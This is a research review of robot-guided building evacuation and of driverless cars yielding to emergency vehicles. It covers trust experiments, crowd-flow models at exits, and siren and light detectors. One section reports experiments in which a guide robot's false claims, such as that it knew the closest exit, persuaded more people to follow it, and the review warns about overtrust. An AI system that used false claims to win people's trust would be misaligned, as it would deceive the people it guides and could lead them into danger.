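When the drone is at the marked point, *H* is about 0.02 and the distance to the goal dominates, so the drone leads. *H* rises to 0.5 at one metre from that point and 0.98 at two metres, where the drone goes back towards the person. *T* grows over the five seconds, so the plan ends by heading for the goal. *P* is zero in a straight corridor and rises near a turn, especially one with several possible routes, because people need longer there to see which way the drone has gone.

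In simulations, the drone was visible to the evacuee about 87% of the time. On a simple office plan, the average trip took 140 seconds, compared with 205 seconds for a version of handing on. In a simulated forest, it took 542 seconds, compared with 274 for handing on, because the drone kept losing the evacuee and going back. The comparison is biased toward handing on, since Chen and colleagues assumed that the evacuee would always walk to the next checkpoint.

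They also tried the drone with a real person in an L-shaped corridor. With the extra caution at the turn, the person's path stayed closer to the drone's (1.08 metres apart by the study's measure, down from 1.34), but their top speed fell from 1.42 to 1.07 metres per second. The follower was cooperative and the comparison used only four sets of paths, so the test shows little more than that the planner runs on a real drone. Slower walking may be acceptable when leading one person who might get lost, but a poor choice when others are waiting behind.

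A moving guide robot also has to detect when someone has stopped following. *Near Real-Time Position Tracking for Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023) proposes using a building's existing security cameras for this. The robot would then need less onboard computing power, and schools and high-rise blocks would not have to pay for a new tracking system.

### What explanations change

Only 12% of participants in the virtual office followed the robot after it took a detour and then headed away from a running crowd. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues repeated this situation with 240 new participants in an online experiment at Penn State, this time having the robot display one of four messages (*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, 2020).

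When the robot just asked people whether they would like to follow it, 22% did. Adding "because I am a robot", which gives no real reason, raised this to 25%. With "because I am an emergency robot", 32% followed, and with "because I know the closest exit", 44% did. Only the last two did significantly better than no message, so the apparent effect of "because I am a robot" may be due to chance. The figure for no message came from the earlier experiment, not from a group recruited at the same time.

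When a robot that had taken a detour gave the best one-sentence message, about as many people followed it as had followed a robot that had made no detour against the same crowd (45%). But the message was false, because the two exits were equally far away, and participants did not have time to check it.

A longer message did not help. In a second experiment with 120 people, the robot said that an emergency had occurred, that it knew where the emergency was and that it could use its camera to find an unblocked exit. The longer message persuaded 39% of participants, compared with 42% for the short one, and added 7.5 seconds to evacuations that typically took about half a minute. Professionals who direct evacuations train to avoid conversation for this reason.

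### When an apology works

A robot can also apologise for its mistake or promise to do better. Robinette and colleagues tested trust repair in a 2015 experiment set in another virtual office. In an emergency, 71% of people followed a robot that had earlier led them efficiently to a meeting room, and 24% followed one that had taken a detour. The researchers then added a speech bubble to the robot that had taken the detour. It appeared either when the robot reached the room or during the emergency, when people were choosing which way to go.

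An apology or promise on arrival made no significant difference. The same sort of message during the emergency made people about as likely to follow the robot as they were to follow the efficient one. An empty speech bubble did not, so the words mattered as well as the extra attention. The researchers suspected that a promise about "this time" is more convincing than one about a "next time" that may never come. The evidence on timing is firmer for promises, because early and late apologies did not differ significantly.

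Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, repeated the comparison and found a larger gap. Following was 23% after an early message and 70% after a late one. They also tested some explanations:

- **Reading time.** Late messages that disappeared after five seconds worked about as well as permanent ones (68%), but only 53% of people followed after three seconds. People probably have to take the message in.
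- **Fading memory.** A shorter survey between the mistake and the emergency moved the early figure up to 33% and the late one down to 58%. Neither change was significant.
- **The emergency itself.** When the robot's offer came without an emergency, 42% followed after an early message and 50% after a late one, much as if they had tossed a coin.

Both experiments excluded people who could not say afterwards what the robot's message had been. In 2018, this removed 234 of the 558 participants. The exclusion may have exaggerated how much a late message would help in a real evacuation, where some people would miss it. Everybody had time to read an early message in the meeting room, but someone who ran straight for an exit sign had little chance to read a late one. The check would tend to remove such people, who did not follow the robot, from the late group. The groups ended up almost the same size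 (31 early, 33 late), so the check did not simply remove more people from one group, but it may have removed different kinds of people from each.

### Persuasion and faulty robots

All of these messages came from a robot that had led people badly, and none contained evidence that it had improved. The robot happened to point to a real exit each time, so the people it persuaded to follow it again came to no harm. The same messages would presumably have persuaded them if it had been pointing into smoke. The 2015 experiment also included the message "This exit is closer", which was roughly as untrue as the later claim about the closest exit and also worked.

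Nayyar and colleagues warned that explanations may lead people to trust robots too much. No experiment here tested a message meant to discourage people from following the robot, such as "I am lost, use the exit signs". This would be an obvious thing to test, since a robot can sometimes detect that it is stuck or has lost track of its position.

Handing people on makes them less likely to follow a robot that has made a mistake, but in the virtual office it reduced how many followed the good robot nearly as much, so it doesn't solve the problem. A useful design would widen the gap between the share of people who follow a good robot and the share who follow a bad one. The gap was largest in the 2015 experiment, where 71% followed the good robot and 24% the bad one, a difference of 47 percentage points. In the 2019 experiment, the gap for the accompanying robot was only 15 points when there was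 no crowd.

Being able to see another exit may explain much of the difference. The 2015 participants could see a marked exit sign when they chose, and 126 of the 149 who did not follow the robot went to that exit. In 2019, neither exit was in view, so people who distrusted the robot had nowhere obvious to go. The experiments differed in other ways too, and nobody has varied the sign alone. Still, keeping exit signs lit and in view beside a guide robot is cheap and is the most promising safeguard in these results, although a late apology or promise closed the gap even with the sign in view.

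### Predicting where a follower will go

A robot that could predict people's movements could slow down before they fell behind. Nayyar and colleagues tried to learn such predictions from the 14 trials in which a single robot, driven by a hidden operator, accompanied one person. The participants were aged 20 to 65 and did not know that an alarm would sound.

Cameras in the corridors filmed each evacuation. Software located the person's left ankle in every frame, and a second program located the robot. The researchers had photographed objects at known distances from each camera, which let them convert image positions into floor positions. They smoothed the tracks and trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard machine-learning method, to predict the person's position from the person's and robot's positions a quarter of a second earlier.

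The researchers excluded two people who did not follow the robot. They tested the method by training it on 11 of the remaining 12 people and predicting the movements of the twelfth, and repeated this for each of the 12. The average error was 9.9 centimetres and varied little from person to person.

That is less impressive than it sounds. Somebody walking at 1.2 metres per second covers 30 centimetres in a quarter of a second, and the paper does not report how accurate it would be to assume that people keep walking in the same direction at the same speed. That assumption would often be good in a corridor.

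The model did not work well in another building. On five runs from a virtual evacuation, with a different layout, scale and walking speed, its average error was 6.7 metres, which may be enough to make a robot look for its follower in the wrong corridor. The researchers considered this error reasonable given how different the data were. The virtual tracks also recorded positions only once a second, so the model had to work with older information than it had in training.

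A more basic limitation is that the two people who did not follow the robot were left out. A model trained only on followers cannot learn what people do just before they give up on the robot, which is what a guide robot most needs to predict.

Wagner's group sees wider uses for such models, which could estimate from a school's floor plan how long each class would take to follow a robot out, or make simulated crowds behave more like real people. The group accepts that what people do after an explosion and fire is unlikely to predict what they would do in a small, unthreatening fire, and that it would need to repeat trials in real buildings from time to time.

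### Teams of robots

Recent work on teams of robots has mostly been done in simulation. In a 2025 wildfire simulation, people reached safety much sooner when a team of drones found and intercepted them than they did without drones. *PA-SaR* (Dimša, Grouev and colleagues, 2026) simulated a burning area in which some robots kept searching while others led the people they had found to an exit. Robots that alternated between approaching a person and leading them rescued more people than robots that led continuously, but did not detectably reduce deaths or increase the simulated victims' trust. Searching more of the area did not always lead to more rescues, because a robot still had to guide each person out.

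That study simulated its victims and represented their trust as a number that rose or fell according to the researchers' own rules. The result can help engineers choose between control methods, but it is not evidence of whether a frightened person would follow a robot.

Zhou and colleagues tested a team of robots on people, though the robots were only trying to keep out of the way. Half of the participants had a virtual corridor with niches in the walls, and the other half had a plain one. The first group felt calmer when the robots pulled into the niches than the second group did when the robots pulled over to the wall. When the robots drove along the wall past empty niches, people felt more delayed, even though their own path was clear. Niches involve a tradeoff for robots that pass people from one robot to the next, because a robot in a niche is out of the crowd's way but its arms and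 screen are harder to see from down the corridor.

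## How do crowds pass through exits, and what does a robot in the way change?

A robot parked in a doorway narrows the exit. By the standard engineering calculation, a machine 0.6 metres wide can add about 50 seconds to the time 200 people need to get through a double door. Some researchers hope that a well-placed obstacle, or a robot moving in front of a crowd, could instead get people out sooner, but simulations support this better than experiments with people do.

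Researchers model a crowd at an exit in two main ways. The hydraulic method treats the crowd as a fluid and calculates how many people per second can pass through an opening. The social force model treats each person as a particle moved by forces and calculates each person's path.

### The door calculation

The hydraulic method starts from density, the number of people per square metre of floor. Multiplying density by walking speed gives specific flow:

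specific flow = density × speed

People slow down as a crowd thickens, so packing more of them together raises the flow only up to a point. In the version from the Society of Fire Protection Engineers, speed on level ground falls in a straight line:

speed = 1.4 × (1 − 0.266 × density)

At one person per square metre, people walk at 1.03 metres per second and the specific flow is also 1.03. At 1.88 people per square metre, they slow to 0.7 metres per second, but the flow reaches its maximum of 1.32, which is also CFPA Europe's figure for doorways. At three people per square metre, the flow falls to 0.85. Campbell (2018) summarises the rest of the method in *The Impact of Stairwell Queues on Egress Time From a Floor*: no part of the route can exceed its maximum specific flow, and where streams merge, the flow out equals the sum of the flows in.

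Usable width is also called effective width. *Effective-width model for evacuation flow* (1982) used it in a formula for stairwells, derived from evacuation drills on crowded exit stairs and supplemented by film of people moving through large public venues.

Suppose 200 people queue at a door 2.0 metres wide. They leave 0.15 metres empty at each side, so the usable width is 1.7 metres. At 1.3 people per second per metre, they need:

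200 ÷ (1.3 × 1.7) = 90 seconds

A robot 0.6 metres wide parked in the opening cuts the usable width to 1.1 metres:

200 ÷ (1.3 × 1.1) = 140 seconds

That leaves out the clearance people keep from the robot. If they keep 0.1 metres away on each exposed side, the result depends on where the robot stands.

| Position of the robot | Usable width | Time for 200 people | Widest clear gap |
|---|---|---|---|
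| No robot | 1.70 m | 90 s | 2.0 m |
| Against one side of the frame | 1.15 m | 134 s | 1.4 m |
| In the middle | 0.90 m | 171 s | 0.7 m |

A robot against the frame does less damage because it covers a strip that people would have left empty anyway.

The last column matters most to someone in a wheelchair. US accessibility standards call for about 0.81 metres of clear width at a door, and a robot in the middle leaves 0.7 metres on either side. The hydraulic method treats such a door as roughly half open, but many wheelchair users could not get through, and one who got stuck would block everyone behind them in that gap. People using walking frames or carrying someone on a stretcher could have the same trouble. Most of the crowd experiments below are little help here, because their participants were students and soldiers and their doors were 0.69 or 0.75 metres wide.

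The figure of 1.3 is a planning value, and real flows vary widely. Gwynne, Kratchman and Kuligowski, in work published by the US standards institute NIST, warn that engineers can overestimate the flow through an exit if they consider only its width, because the opening mechanism and people's response to it also matter. But Spanish soldiers leaving a gym passed through a 75-centimetre door at 2.9 people per second, about five times the calculated flow for that width. The times in the table are therefore rough, although the ranking of the robot's positions should hold.

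The hydraulic method also has no rule for people or machines moving against the crowd. One rough option is to treat half the door as closed when firefighters, or a robot returning to its charger, come in while people are leaving.

### The social force model

Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek (2000), in *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic*, gave each simulated person an equation of motion:

*m* d**v**/d*t* = *m*(*v*₀**e** − **v**)/*τ* + Σ**f**(other people) + Σ**f**(walls)

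The left side is the person's mass times acceleration. The first term on the right is the person's own drive: someone moving at velocity **v** tries to reach a desired speed *v*₀ in a desired direction **e**, and adjusts over a time *τ*. The sums add up the forces from everybody nearby and from the walls. The force from one other person is:

**f** = [*A* e^((*r* − *d*)/*B*) + *k* *s*] **n** + *κ* *s* *u* **t**

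Here *d* is the distance between the two people's centres and *r* is the sum of their radii. The exponential term represents people's wish to keep their distance, and it acts before contact. The other terms apply only when bodies touch and overlap by *s*. The *k* term resists compression and pushes directly away from the other person (direction **n**). The *κ* term is friction, which acts sideways (direction **t**) and grows with *u*, the speed at which the bodies slide past each other. Walls exert the same kinds of force.

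| Symbol | Meaning | Published value |
|---|---|---|
| *m* | Mass ("an average soccer fan") | 80 kg |
| *v*₀ | Desired speed | 0.6 m/s relaxed, 1 m/s normal, up to 1.5 m/s nervous |
| *τ* | Time to adjust speed | 0.5 s |
| *A* | Strength of the wish for distance | 2,000 N |
| *B* | Range of that wish | 0.08 m |
| *k* | Resistance to compression | 120,000 kg/s² |
| *κ* | Friction between bodies | 240,000 kg/(m·s) |
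| – | Body diameter | 0.5 to 0.7 m |

In the model, a person standing still who wants to walk at 1 metre per second pushes forward with 80 kg × 1 m/s ÷ 0.5 s = 160 newtons. The force representing the wish to keep a distance balances this at a gap of about 20 centimetres, so one person waits behind another without touching. In a queue, however, the forward forces add up. If the person at the front of a single file is stuck, 13 people behind who want to walk at a normal pace are enough to press the front two bodies together. If everybody wants to run at 5 metres per second, three are enough. Friction then resists movement between the pressed bodies. If two bodies overlap by one centimetre and slide past each other at half a metre per second, the friction is 1,200 newtons, more than seven times the force with which one person normally pushes forward.

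When several people reach a door together, they press against one another and the frame and lock into an arch across the opening, as grain does above a hopper's outlet. The arch holds people up until it breaks, when a group gets through and another arch forms. Sticco, Cornes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond the "faster is slower" effect*, also attribute the delay to small clusters of people who briefly block the exit.

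Helbing and colleagues simulated 200 people leaving a room 15 metres square through a one-metre exit. The room emptied sooner as the speed people tried to move at rose to about 1.5 metres per second. Above that speed, it emptied more slowly because people jammed together in arches at the exit, a result the researchers called "faster is slower". The effect requires a bottleneck and strong friction between bodies, and it weakens as exits get wider.

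The team tuned the model to ordinary pedestrian flows and could not find suitable data from emergencies to test it. At the desired speed that cleared the crowd fastest, 200 simulated people took about 120 seconds to leave. At the Spanish soldiers' rate, 200 people would get through a narrower door in about 70 seconds, or about 80 seconds if they pushed.

### When pushing slows a crowd

Researchers at the University of Navarra tested the prediction on people in *Experimental evidence of the "Faster Is Slower" effect* (Garcimartín, Zuriguel and colleagues, 2014). They asked 85 architecture students to leave a gym through a 75-centimetre door as fast as they could. The students were told not to push in five drills and were allowed to push moderately in seven. The average time per person was 0.32 seconds without pushing and 0.38 seconds with it, or about 27 and 32 seconds for the whole group.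 The 95% confidence intervals for the two averages overlap slightly, so the size of the difference is uncertain. When the students pushed, the first ten or so got out very quickly, and then the flow dropped as clogs formed.

Longer gaps between one person and the next were rarer, following a power law with an exponent of 5.7 without pushing and 5.0 with it. A lower exponent means more long blockages. If it fell below 2, the average gap would not settle as more drills were run, because occasional very long blockages would dominate it. The exponents in the drills were well above 2, but the team thought a small door and a desperate, dense crowd might bring the exponent below that level.

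In *Experimental proof of Faster-is-Slower in multi-particle systems flowing through bottlenecks* (2015), Pastor, Garcimartín and colleagues repeated the test with 95 volunteers, a 69-centimetre door and three levels of competitiveness. The flow fell as pushing increased, and it also fell among sheep rushing through a door for food. *Two dimensional outflows for cellular automata with shuffle updates* (2015) gives a typical delay of 15 to 20% from competitive behaviour.

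Other results do not show that trying harder to get out slows a crowd down. Feliciani, Zuriguel and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic experimental investigation of the obstacle effect*, analysed 32 drills with 95 students and a 69-centimetre door, apparently the same drills the 2014 team used, and found that competitiveness made no significant difference to the average flow. Their average covered everyone from the first person out to the last, whereas the 2014 team had recommended leaving out the start and end of a drill, when few people are competing for the door. Haghani and Ronchi (2023), in *Revisiting the paper "Simulating dynamical features of escape panic"*, describe an experiment in which people told to leave forcefully, but without aggression, got out at a significantly higher rate than people told to be patient.

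These findings fit together fairly well if we distinguish hurrying from shoving. In *Contact forces and dynamics of pedestrians evacuating a room*, Zuriguel, Echeverría and colleagues (2020) conclude from the experiments that flow drops only when people push one another, because the pressure causes clogs, and that wanting to go faster does not reduce flow on its own. Door width also matters. *When slower is faster* (2015) describes a study of aircraft evacuation in which competition slowed people down at narrow doors and sped them up at wide ones. *Body and mind* (2022), a newer simulation, produced the slowdown at a very narrow door of 60 centimetres once people's desired speed exceeded 1.7 metres per second.

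A robot in a doorway can therefore do more harm than the door calculation implies. Parked in the middle of a two-metre opening, it leaves a 0.7-metre gap on each side, about the width at which pushing slowed the students and soldiers. People who could have hurried through the open door might clog at the gaps. This extrapolates from experiments with single doors, but it is another reason to keep robots out of the middle of an exit.

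### Panic as an assumption

Haghani and Ronchi count 37 uses of the word "panic" in the 2000 paper, and they argue that the evidence for panic was weak from the start. The paper cites an article called *The myth of panic* to support its statement that life-threatening fires sometimes trigger panic. It also cites a study of the deaths before a concert by The Who, which reported that panic had not caused them. Most of the competition there came from people trying to escape the crush.

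Haghani and Ronchi add that later research does not support the idea that people compete with one another when their lives are in danger. Arches form in the laboratory when calm volunteers walk through a narrow opening, and a jam develops wherever people arrive faster than they can get through. People copy others to some extent, but they also consider other things, such as whether they know the building.

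*Pedestrian, Crowd, and Evacuation Dynamics* (2013) defines "panic" in its simulations as more nervous movement, a higher desired speed and a tendency to copy neighbours. It says it does not assume that people in emergencies become ruthless or asocial, "although they sometimes do".

That is a reasonable defence of the equations, which do not need panic to produce a crush. Thirteen people in single file who just want to walk normally will do it. It is a weaker defence of the vocabulary. In one simulation, 90 people look for two invisible exits in a smoky room, and each person's direction is a blend:

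direction = (1 − *p*) × own choice + *p* × average direction of neighbours

Helbing and colleagues call *p* the degree of panic, but following others when the room is full of smoke may be sensible. In the simulation, more people got out with a moderate *p* than with a very low or very high one.

Describing evacuees as panicking affects robot design, because a designer who expects panic will want a robot that calms people and slows them down. If evacuees are cooperating and not pushing, slowing them only delays the evacuation.

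### The dispute over obstacles near exits

Helbing and colleagues also reported that columns placed off-centre in front of an exit improved the flow and prevented dangerous pressure. The usual explanation is that a column absorbs some of the push from behind and leaves a pocket of space next to the door, so fewer people compete for the door at once.

Other simulations found that an obstacle in front of an exit can help people leave faster, but only under some conditions. In *Friction effects and clogging in a cellular automaton model for pedestrian dynamics*, Kirchner, Nishinari and Schadschneider (2003) simulated people crossing a grid with a column three cells wide in front of the door. The room emptied fastest when the column was one cell off-centre, but the column made no difference when friction was set to zero. *Room evacuation in the presence of an obstacle* (Frank and Dorso, 2011)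 showed that an obstacle does not always improve evacuation, even in the social force model.

The best-known experiment in which an obstacle helped people leave faster took place in a Japanese television studio. Yanagisawa, Kimura and colleagues had 50 women in their thirties and forties leave through an exit with and without a 20-centimetre column in front of it, and reported the results in *Introduction of Frictional and Turning Function for Pedestrian Outflow with an Obstacle* (2009). The column raised the flow, by about 7% according to *Influence of Pre-bottleneck Diversion Devices on Pedestrian Flow* (2022). The researchers attributed the increase to three people, instead of four, trying to enter the exit at the same moment. News coverage such as Scientific American's *Strategically Placed Obstacle Near an Exit Can Speed Evacuations* spread the idea more widely.

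But the 2022 paper also describes a trial in which a 45-centimetre board in front of an 82-centimetre door slowed evacuation when the distance between the board and the wall was less than the width of the door. In another trial, barriers slowed evacuation at both low and high levels of competition.

The largest set of tests also came from Navarra. *Redefining the role of obstacles in pedestrian evacuation* (Garcimartín, Maza and colleagues, 2018) describes three series of drills with an obstacle in front of a door. The first used about 88 students and a 300-kilogram column of lorry tyres, a metre across and a metre from the door. The column had no perceptible effect on evacuation times. Because the students had pushed it back by as much as 10 centimetres, the team replaced it for the second series, with 72 students, with a tank holding about a ton of water, 70 centimetres from the door. The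 tank did not move, and it also made no difference. The third series used up to 181 soldiers, in case the earlier crowds had been too small, and tested the tank at three distances from the door.

Zuriguel and colleagues give the soldiers' average flows, each with a margin of error of 0.1. The last column shows how long 180 people would take to pass through the exit at each flow.

| Pushing | Tank's distance from the door | People per second | Time for 180 people |
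|---|---|---|---|
| No | No tank | 2.9 | 62 s |
| No | 60 cm | 2.7 | 67 s |
| Yes | No tank | 2.5 | 72 s |
| Yes | 70 cm | 2.4 | 75 s |
| Yes | 60 cm | 2.3 | 78 s |
| Yes | 50 cm | 2.2 | 82 s |

The 2018 paper compared the gaps between successive people and concluded that the tank's effect was negligible. Feliciani and colleagues instead compared the average flow in each drill and found that the tank significantly reduced it when the soldiers pushed (p = 0.005). Neither analysis found that the tank got people out sooner overall.

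Without the tank, pushing soldiers surged sideways together in waves, which can knock people over. The tank damped these waves and lowered the pressure on the door frame, although not on the wall beside it. But Feliciani and colleagues found that the crowd also became denser on average, and that the worst congestion moved from the door to the channels between the tank and the wall. They point out that compression kills more people in crowd disasters than trampling does, so an obstacle that steadies the crowd but makes it denser may do more harm than good. They would limit obstacles to places such as airports and railway stations, where trained staff can keep density down, and generally avoid them at event venues.

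The dispute isn't fully settled, because the Navarra drills only tested tanks in line with the centre of the door, while the simulations had favoured an off-centre column. Zuriguel and colleagues list off-centre and moving obstacles among the things still to test. The Japanese column was also much thinner than the tank, and may have worked because it took up so little room. A typical service robot would be between the two in width and far easier to move than a ton of water. Students moved 300 kilograms without meaning to, so a pushing crowd could shove a light delivery robot into the doorway or knock it over.

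### Robots that move to regulate a crowd

If pushing at the door slows people down, a robot further back might help by making them arrive more slowly. Researchers at Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey had simulated this with the social force model, and Chen, Jiang and Guo (2018) tested part of the idea with a real robot in *Pedestrian-Robot Interaction Experiments in an Exit Corridor*. The robot drives from side to side across a corridor, and people slow down or swerve to avoid it. A controller could in principle change the robot's speed to hold the crowd at a chosen pace.

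Eleven people walked towards an exit door through an area 10 metres long and 4 metres wide, at a normal or a faster pace. The robot swept the full width of the corridor at up to 0.2 metres per second in its slow setting and 0.8 in its fast one. The team tested each walking pace with no robot, the slow robot and the fast robot, running each combination three times. People walked more slowly when the robot was there, and more slowly still when it moved faster. The effect was larger on people who were walking fast. These results matched the trends in the simulations.

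The experiment showed that a robot can slow people down, but it did not test whether slowing them gets a crowd out sooner. The eleven people were too few to make a dense crowd, nobody pushed, and the team measured walking speed instead of evacuation time. Chen, Jiang and Guo say they would have liked to vary the density.

Judging by the soldiers' drills, even a robot that stopped all pushing without otherwise slowing the crowd would raise the flow only from 2.5 to 2.9 people per second, which would get 180 people out about 10 seconds sooner. If the robot held people back so much that the door was sometimes empty, some or all of that gain would be lost. There may be nothing to gain at a wide door or with a crowd that isn't pushing.

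Xu, Song and Zhang (2021), in *Effect of A Moving Obstacle on Pedestrian Evacuation Simulation*, also used social force simulations to try to show that a moving obstacle can improve the flow through an ordinary exit. This line of work is somewhat circular because the social force model produces clogging when people hurry, so simulations based on it will tend to show a benefit from a device that slows them. In experiments with real people, clogging occurred when they shoved.

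A robot can also regulate a crowd by diverting part of it to a quieter exit. Boukas and colleagues combined a crowd simulation with a real robot to do this, but only about 12% of people followed the robot. In the example of the two-metre door, sending 12% of the 200 people elsewhere would shorten the queue by 11 seconds. Sending half of them would shorten it by 45 seconds, so the gain depends mainly on how many people the robot can persuade.

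### Robots already in the corridor

Most robots in a building will be there to deliver or clean. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) deals with ordinary crowds and identifies narrow corridors and bottlenecks as places where a robot must avoid holding up the flow. It treats travelling with the main stream and travelling against it as separate problems, with or without a few people coming the other way.

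The evidence for evacuations is more indirect. The virtual hotel fire of Zhou and colleagues had no crowd. *Influence of Pre-bottleneck Diversion Devices on Pedestrian Flow* describes an experiment in which long, narrow barriers along a walkway made pedestrian flow less efficient. A row of robots parked nose to tail would have a similar shape. Wall niches for robots should not be so large that people spread into them. In a simulation by Helbing and colleagues, widening the middle of a three-metre corridor cut people's forward progress by about 20%, because they spread out and then had to squeeze back together where it narrowed.

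Driving against the stream looks like the worst choice, because a robot going the wrong way takes up width that people need. For the same reason, Helbing and colleagues' advice to prevent counterflows when large crowds are leaving does not depend on the social force model's assumption that delays make people impatient, impatient people want to move faster, and the extra pushing causes more delay.

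A robot that cannot get clear of the route before the crowd arrives may do least harm by leaving with it. Suppose the 0.6-metre robot drives out through the middle of the two-metre door and takes two seconds to clear it. For those two seconds, the usable width falls from 1.7 to 0.9 metres, and the door passes about two fewer people:

0.8 × 1.3 × 2 = 2.1 people

That adds about one second to the queue, provided nobody hesitates around the robot. If the robot stalls in the doorway, the delay is about 80 seconds.

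## How does a driverless vehicle notice an emergency vehicle and make way?

Like a robot in a doorway, a driverless car with an ambulance behind it must get out of the way before the ambulance reaches it. The car may have less than seven seconds. In that time, its automated driving system must detect the ambulance, locate it, predict its path, choose a manoeuvre, confirm that there is room and move aside. It must then judge when to drive on. Experimental siren and light detectors do well in tests, but mostly at short range and in open surroundings. There is less evidence that driverless cars can reliably obey a police officer directing traffic.

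### What a human driver has to do

How a driver should respond to flashing lights depends on whether the emergency vehicle is moving. When one approaches, US drivers generally have to pull over to the right, clear of any junction, and stay there until it has passed. When one is parked, "move over" laws in all 50 states require drivers to change to a lane further away, or to slow down if they can't. A driverless car that wrongly applies the first rule to a parked fire engine may pull over behind it and obstruct the scene.

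| Step | Emergency vehicle approaching | Emergency vehicle parked |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice the siren or lights | Notice the lights, often with no siren |
| Locate | Judge where it is coming from | Judge which lane or shoulder it occupies |
| Predict | Consider its likely route | Expect people on foot and closed lanes |
| Choose | Pull to the side and stop | Change lanes or slow down |
| Confirm | Check the space and keep the junction clear | Check that the next lane is free |
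| Resume | Wait until it has passed | Speed up once beyond the scene |

The rules for making way vary between countries. According to *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a set of test questions for driving models, drivers should pull left in the UK if it is safe, and open a corridor in China. In India they should move left towards the kerb and keep at least 50 metres away, and obstructing an emergency vehicle can lead to a fine of 10,000 rupees and up to six months in prison. *DriveCombo* (2026), another set of test questions, cites Article 53 of China's Road Traffic Safety Law and marks it wrong to wait until an ambulance is within five metres before considering whether to yield.

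### A seven-second budget

In an invented example, a car is standing in a lane when its system detects an ambulance 150 metres behind, travelling at 22 metres per second (about 80 km/h). The ambulance will arrive in:

150 ÷ 22 = 6.8 seconds

Suppose the car has to drive eight metres, diagonally, to reach the kerb and stop again. If it speeds up and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, the move takes:

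2 × √(8 ÷ 1.5) = 4.6 seconds

That leaves 2.2 seconds for everything else. A siren detector that needs four seconds of sound before it responds would take too long. One that needs one second would leave 1.2 seconds to locate the ambulance, predict its path and check the kerb.

In practice the car has less than 6.8 seconds, because the ambulance driver has to react to a blocked lane well before reaching it. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the ambulance needs about 60 metres to stop, so its driver must start braking about four seconds after the car detects the ambulance, unless the car is already visibly moving aside.

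Buildings can hide an ambulance for most of the time a driverless vehicle has to respond. If the ambulance turns out of a side street 40 metres away, the cameras give only 1.8 seconds' warning. The siren may be audible sooner, but echoes make its direction harder to judge. *An auditory-visual cooperative perception method for honking vehicle localization* (Yuan, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that echoes and background noise reduce both the accuracy and the range of locating vehicles by sound. The study was about horns, but walls also reflect the sound of sirens.

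A queue can make pulling over impossible. A car with two metres of space in front of it cannot make the eight-metre move until the car ahead has gone. If each driver sets off a second after the one in front, the fifth car starts four seconds late and finishes after 8.6 seconds. Parked cars along the kerb or cross traffic beyond a red light may also block the way. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers to make way while still complying with traffic signs, so driving through the red light is not a simple solution. Such a queue would slow the ambulance, but a boxed-in car may help most by staying put and leaving the neighbouring lane open, since a car that gets halfway out can block two lanes.

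### Listening for a siren

A siren can reach a car's microphones before the ambulance comes into view. *Enhancing Road Safety with AI-Powered System for Effective Detection and Localization* (Banchero, Vacalebri-Lloret and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a microphone at each corner of a car, inside a casing that cuts wind noise. Every second, the software analyses the latest four seconds of sound. A neural network first classifies the sound as a siren, a horn or neither. Other software then removes background noise and compares the sound's arrival times at all six pairs of microphones to work out its direction.

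Distance is harder to estimate, because a quiet siren nearby can sound as loud as a powerful one far away. The team relied on air and road surfaces absorbing high frequencies more than low ones. If the siren's higher harmonics are weak compared with its lower ones, it is probably distant.

In an open-air car park, the detector found every siren, and 92% of its detections were correct. Some of the false detections occurred because the four-second audio block still contained the end of a siren. The average error in direction was 10.3 degrees, and the software put 82% of recordings in the right distance band (under 20 metres, 20 to 50 metres, or beyond 50 metres).

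An error of 10.3 degrees is about nine metres sideways at a distance of 50 metres. That is enough to tell whether an ambulance is behind or ahead, but not which lane it is in. The tests were also fairly easy, because the siren was a megaphone, the listening car stood still and no tall buildings reflected the sound. Sirens passing close by were more difficult, and the system detected 77% of them. Even so, the system was clearly more accurate than earlier models trained on simulated sound, which Banchero and colleagues report were off by more than 35 degrees on real recordings.

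The car's bodywork also blocks sound from reaching some of its microphones clearly. In *Spatio-Temporal Calibration of a Vehicle-Mounted Microphone Array for Autonomous Driving*, Seegert, Taupitz and colleagues (2026) calibrated an array of eight microphones on a car by bursting balloons around it, and gave less weight to arrival times from the obstructed microphones. The array then tracked a moving sound source to within a few degrees of the direction measured by the car's lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances.

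Emergency vehicles don't always use sirens, and vehicles are hard to locate from ordinary traffic noise. *AcousticBEV* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 32 roof microphones and a tenth of a second of sound to locate moving vehicles within 30 metres. Its dataset from Delft has 4,980 samples, recorded at speeds from 0 to 50 km/h. A detection counted as correct if it was within 5 degrees and 5 metres of the vehicle. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the system scored about 48% with at most one vehicle nearby and 45% with two or three.

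### Looking for flashing lights

Cameras can detect a silent emergency vehicle if its lights are on. In *A 360° Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection*, Vacalebri-Lloret, Banchero and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find the lights, because emergency vehicles look different from one town to the next. They collected 3,049 images from videos of emergency vehicles in six European countries. On the test images, the detector reached 94.9% precision and 94.1% recall, where a vehicle counted as found if the software detected any of its lights.

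The team then fitted four wide-angle cameras to a car and placed a second car with a small blue lamp at measured distances. The last column shows how long an ambulance would take to arrive at the speed in the example.

| Distance | Frames with the lamp detected, day | Frames with the lamp detected, night | Time to arrival at 22 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 98% | 100% | 1.4 s |
| 40 m | 63% | 99% | 1.8 s |
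| 50 m | 23% | 93% | 2.3 s |
| 60 m | 6% | 59% | 2.7 s |
| 70 m | 0% | 31% | 3.2 s |

All of these times are shorter than the 4.6-second move to the kerb. A full-sized light bar should be detectable from further away, and Vacalebri-Lloret and colleagues point out that a few good frames are enough to raise an alert, but a system that reacts to so few will also react to more false detections. The test images all came from footage of emergency vehicles, so the precision figure does not measure how often the detector would mistake a shop sign for an ambulance on an ordinary drive. The detector would also need retraining for places where emergency vehicles use red lights.

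Lidar measures shape and motion, even in the dark, so it can confirm that something large is approaching but not that it is on an emergency call. Radio alerts could avoid much of this problem, because a car could detect an ambulance that transmitted its position, speed and route even around corners or behind a queue of traffic. But a car that received no alert could not assume that no emergency vehicle was coming, because some would have no transmitter.

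### When the lights hide the vehicle

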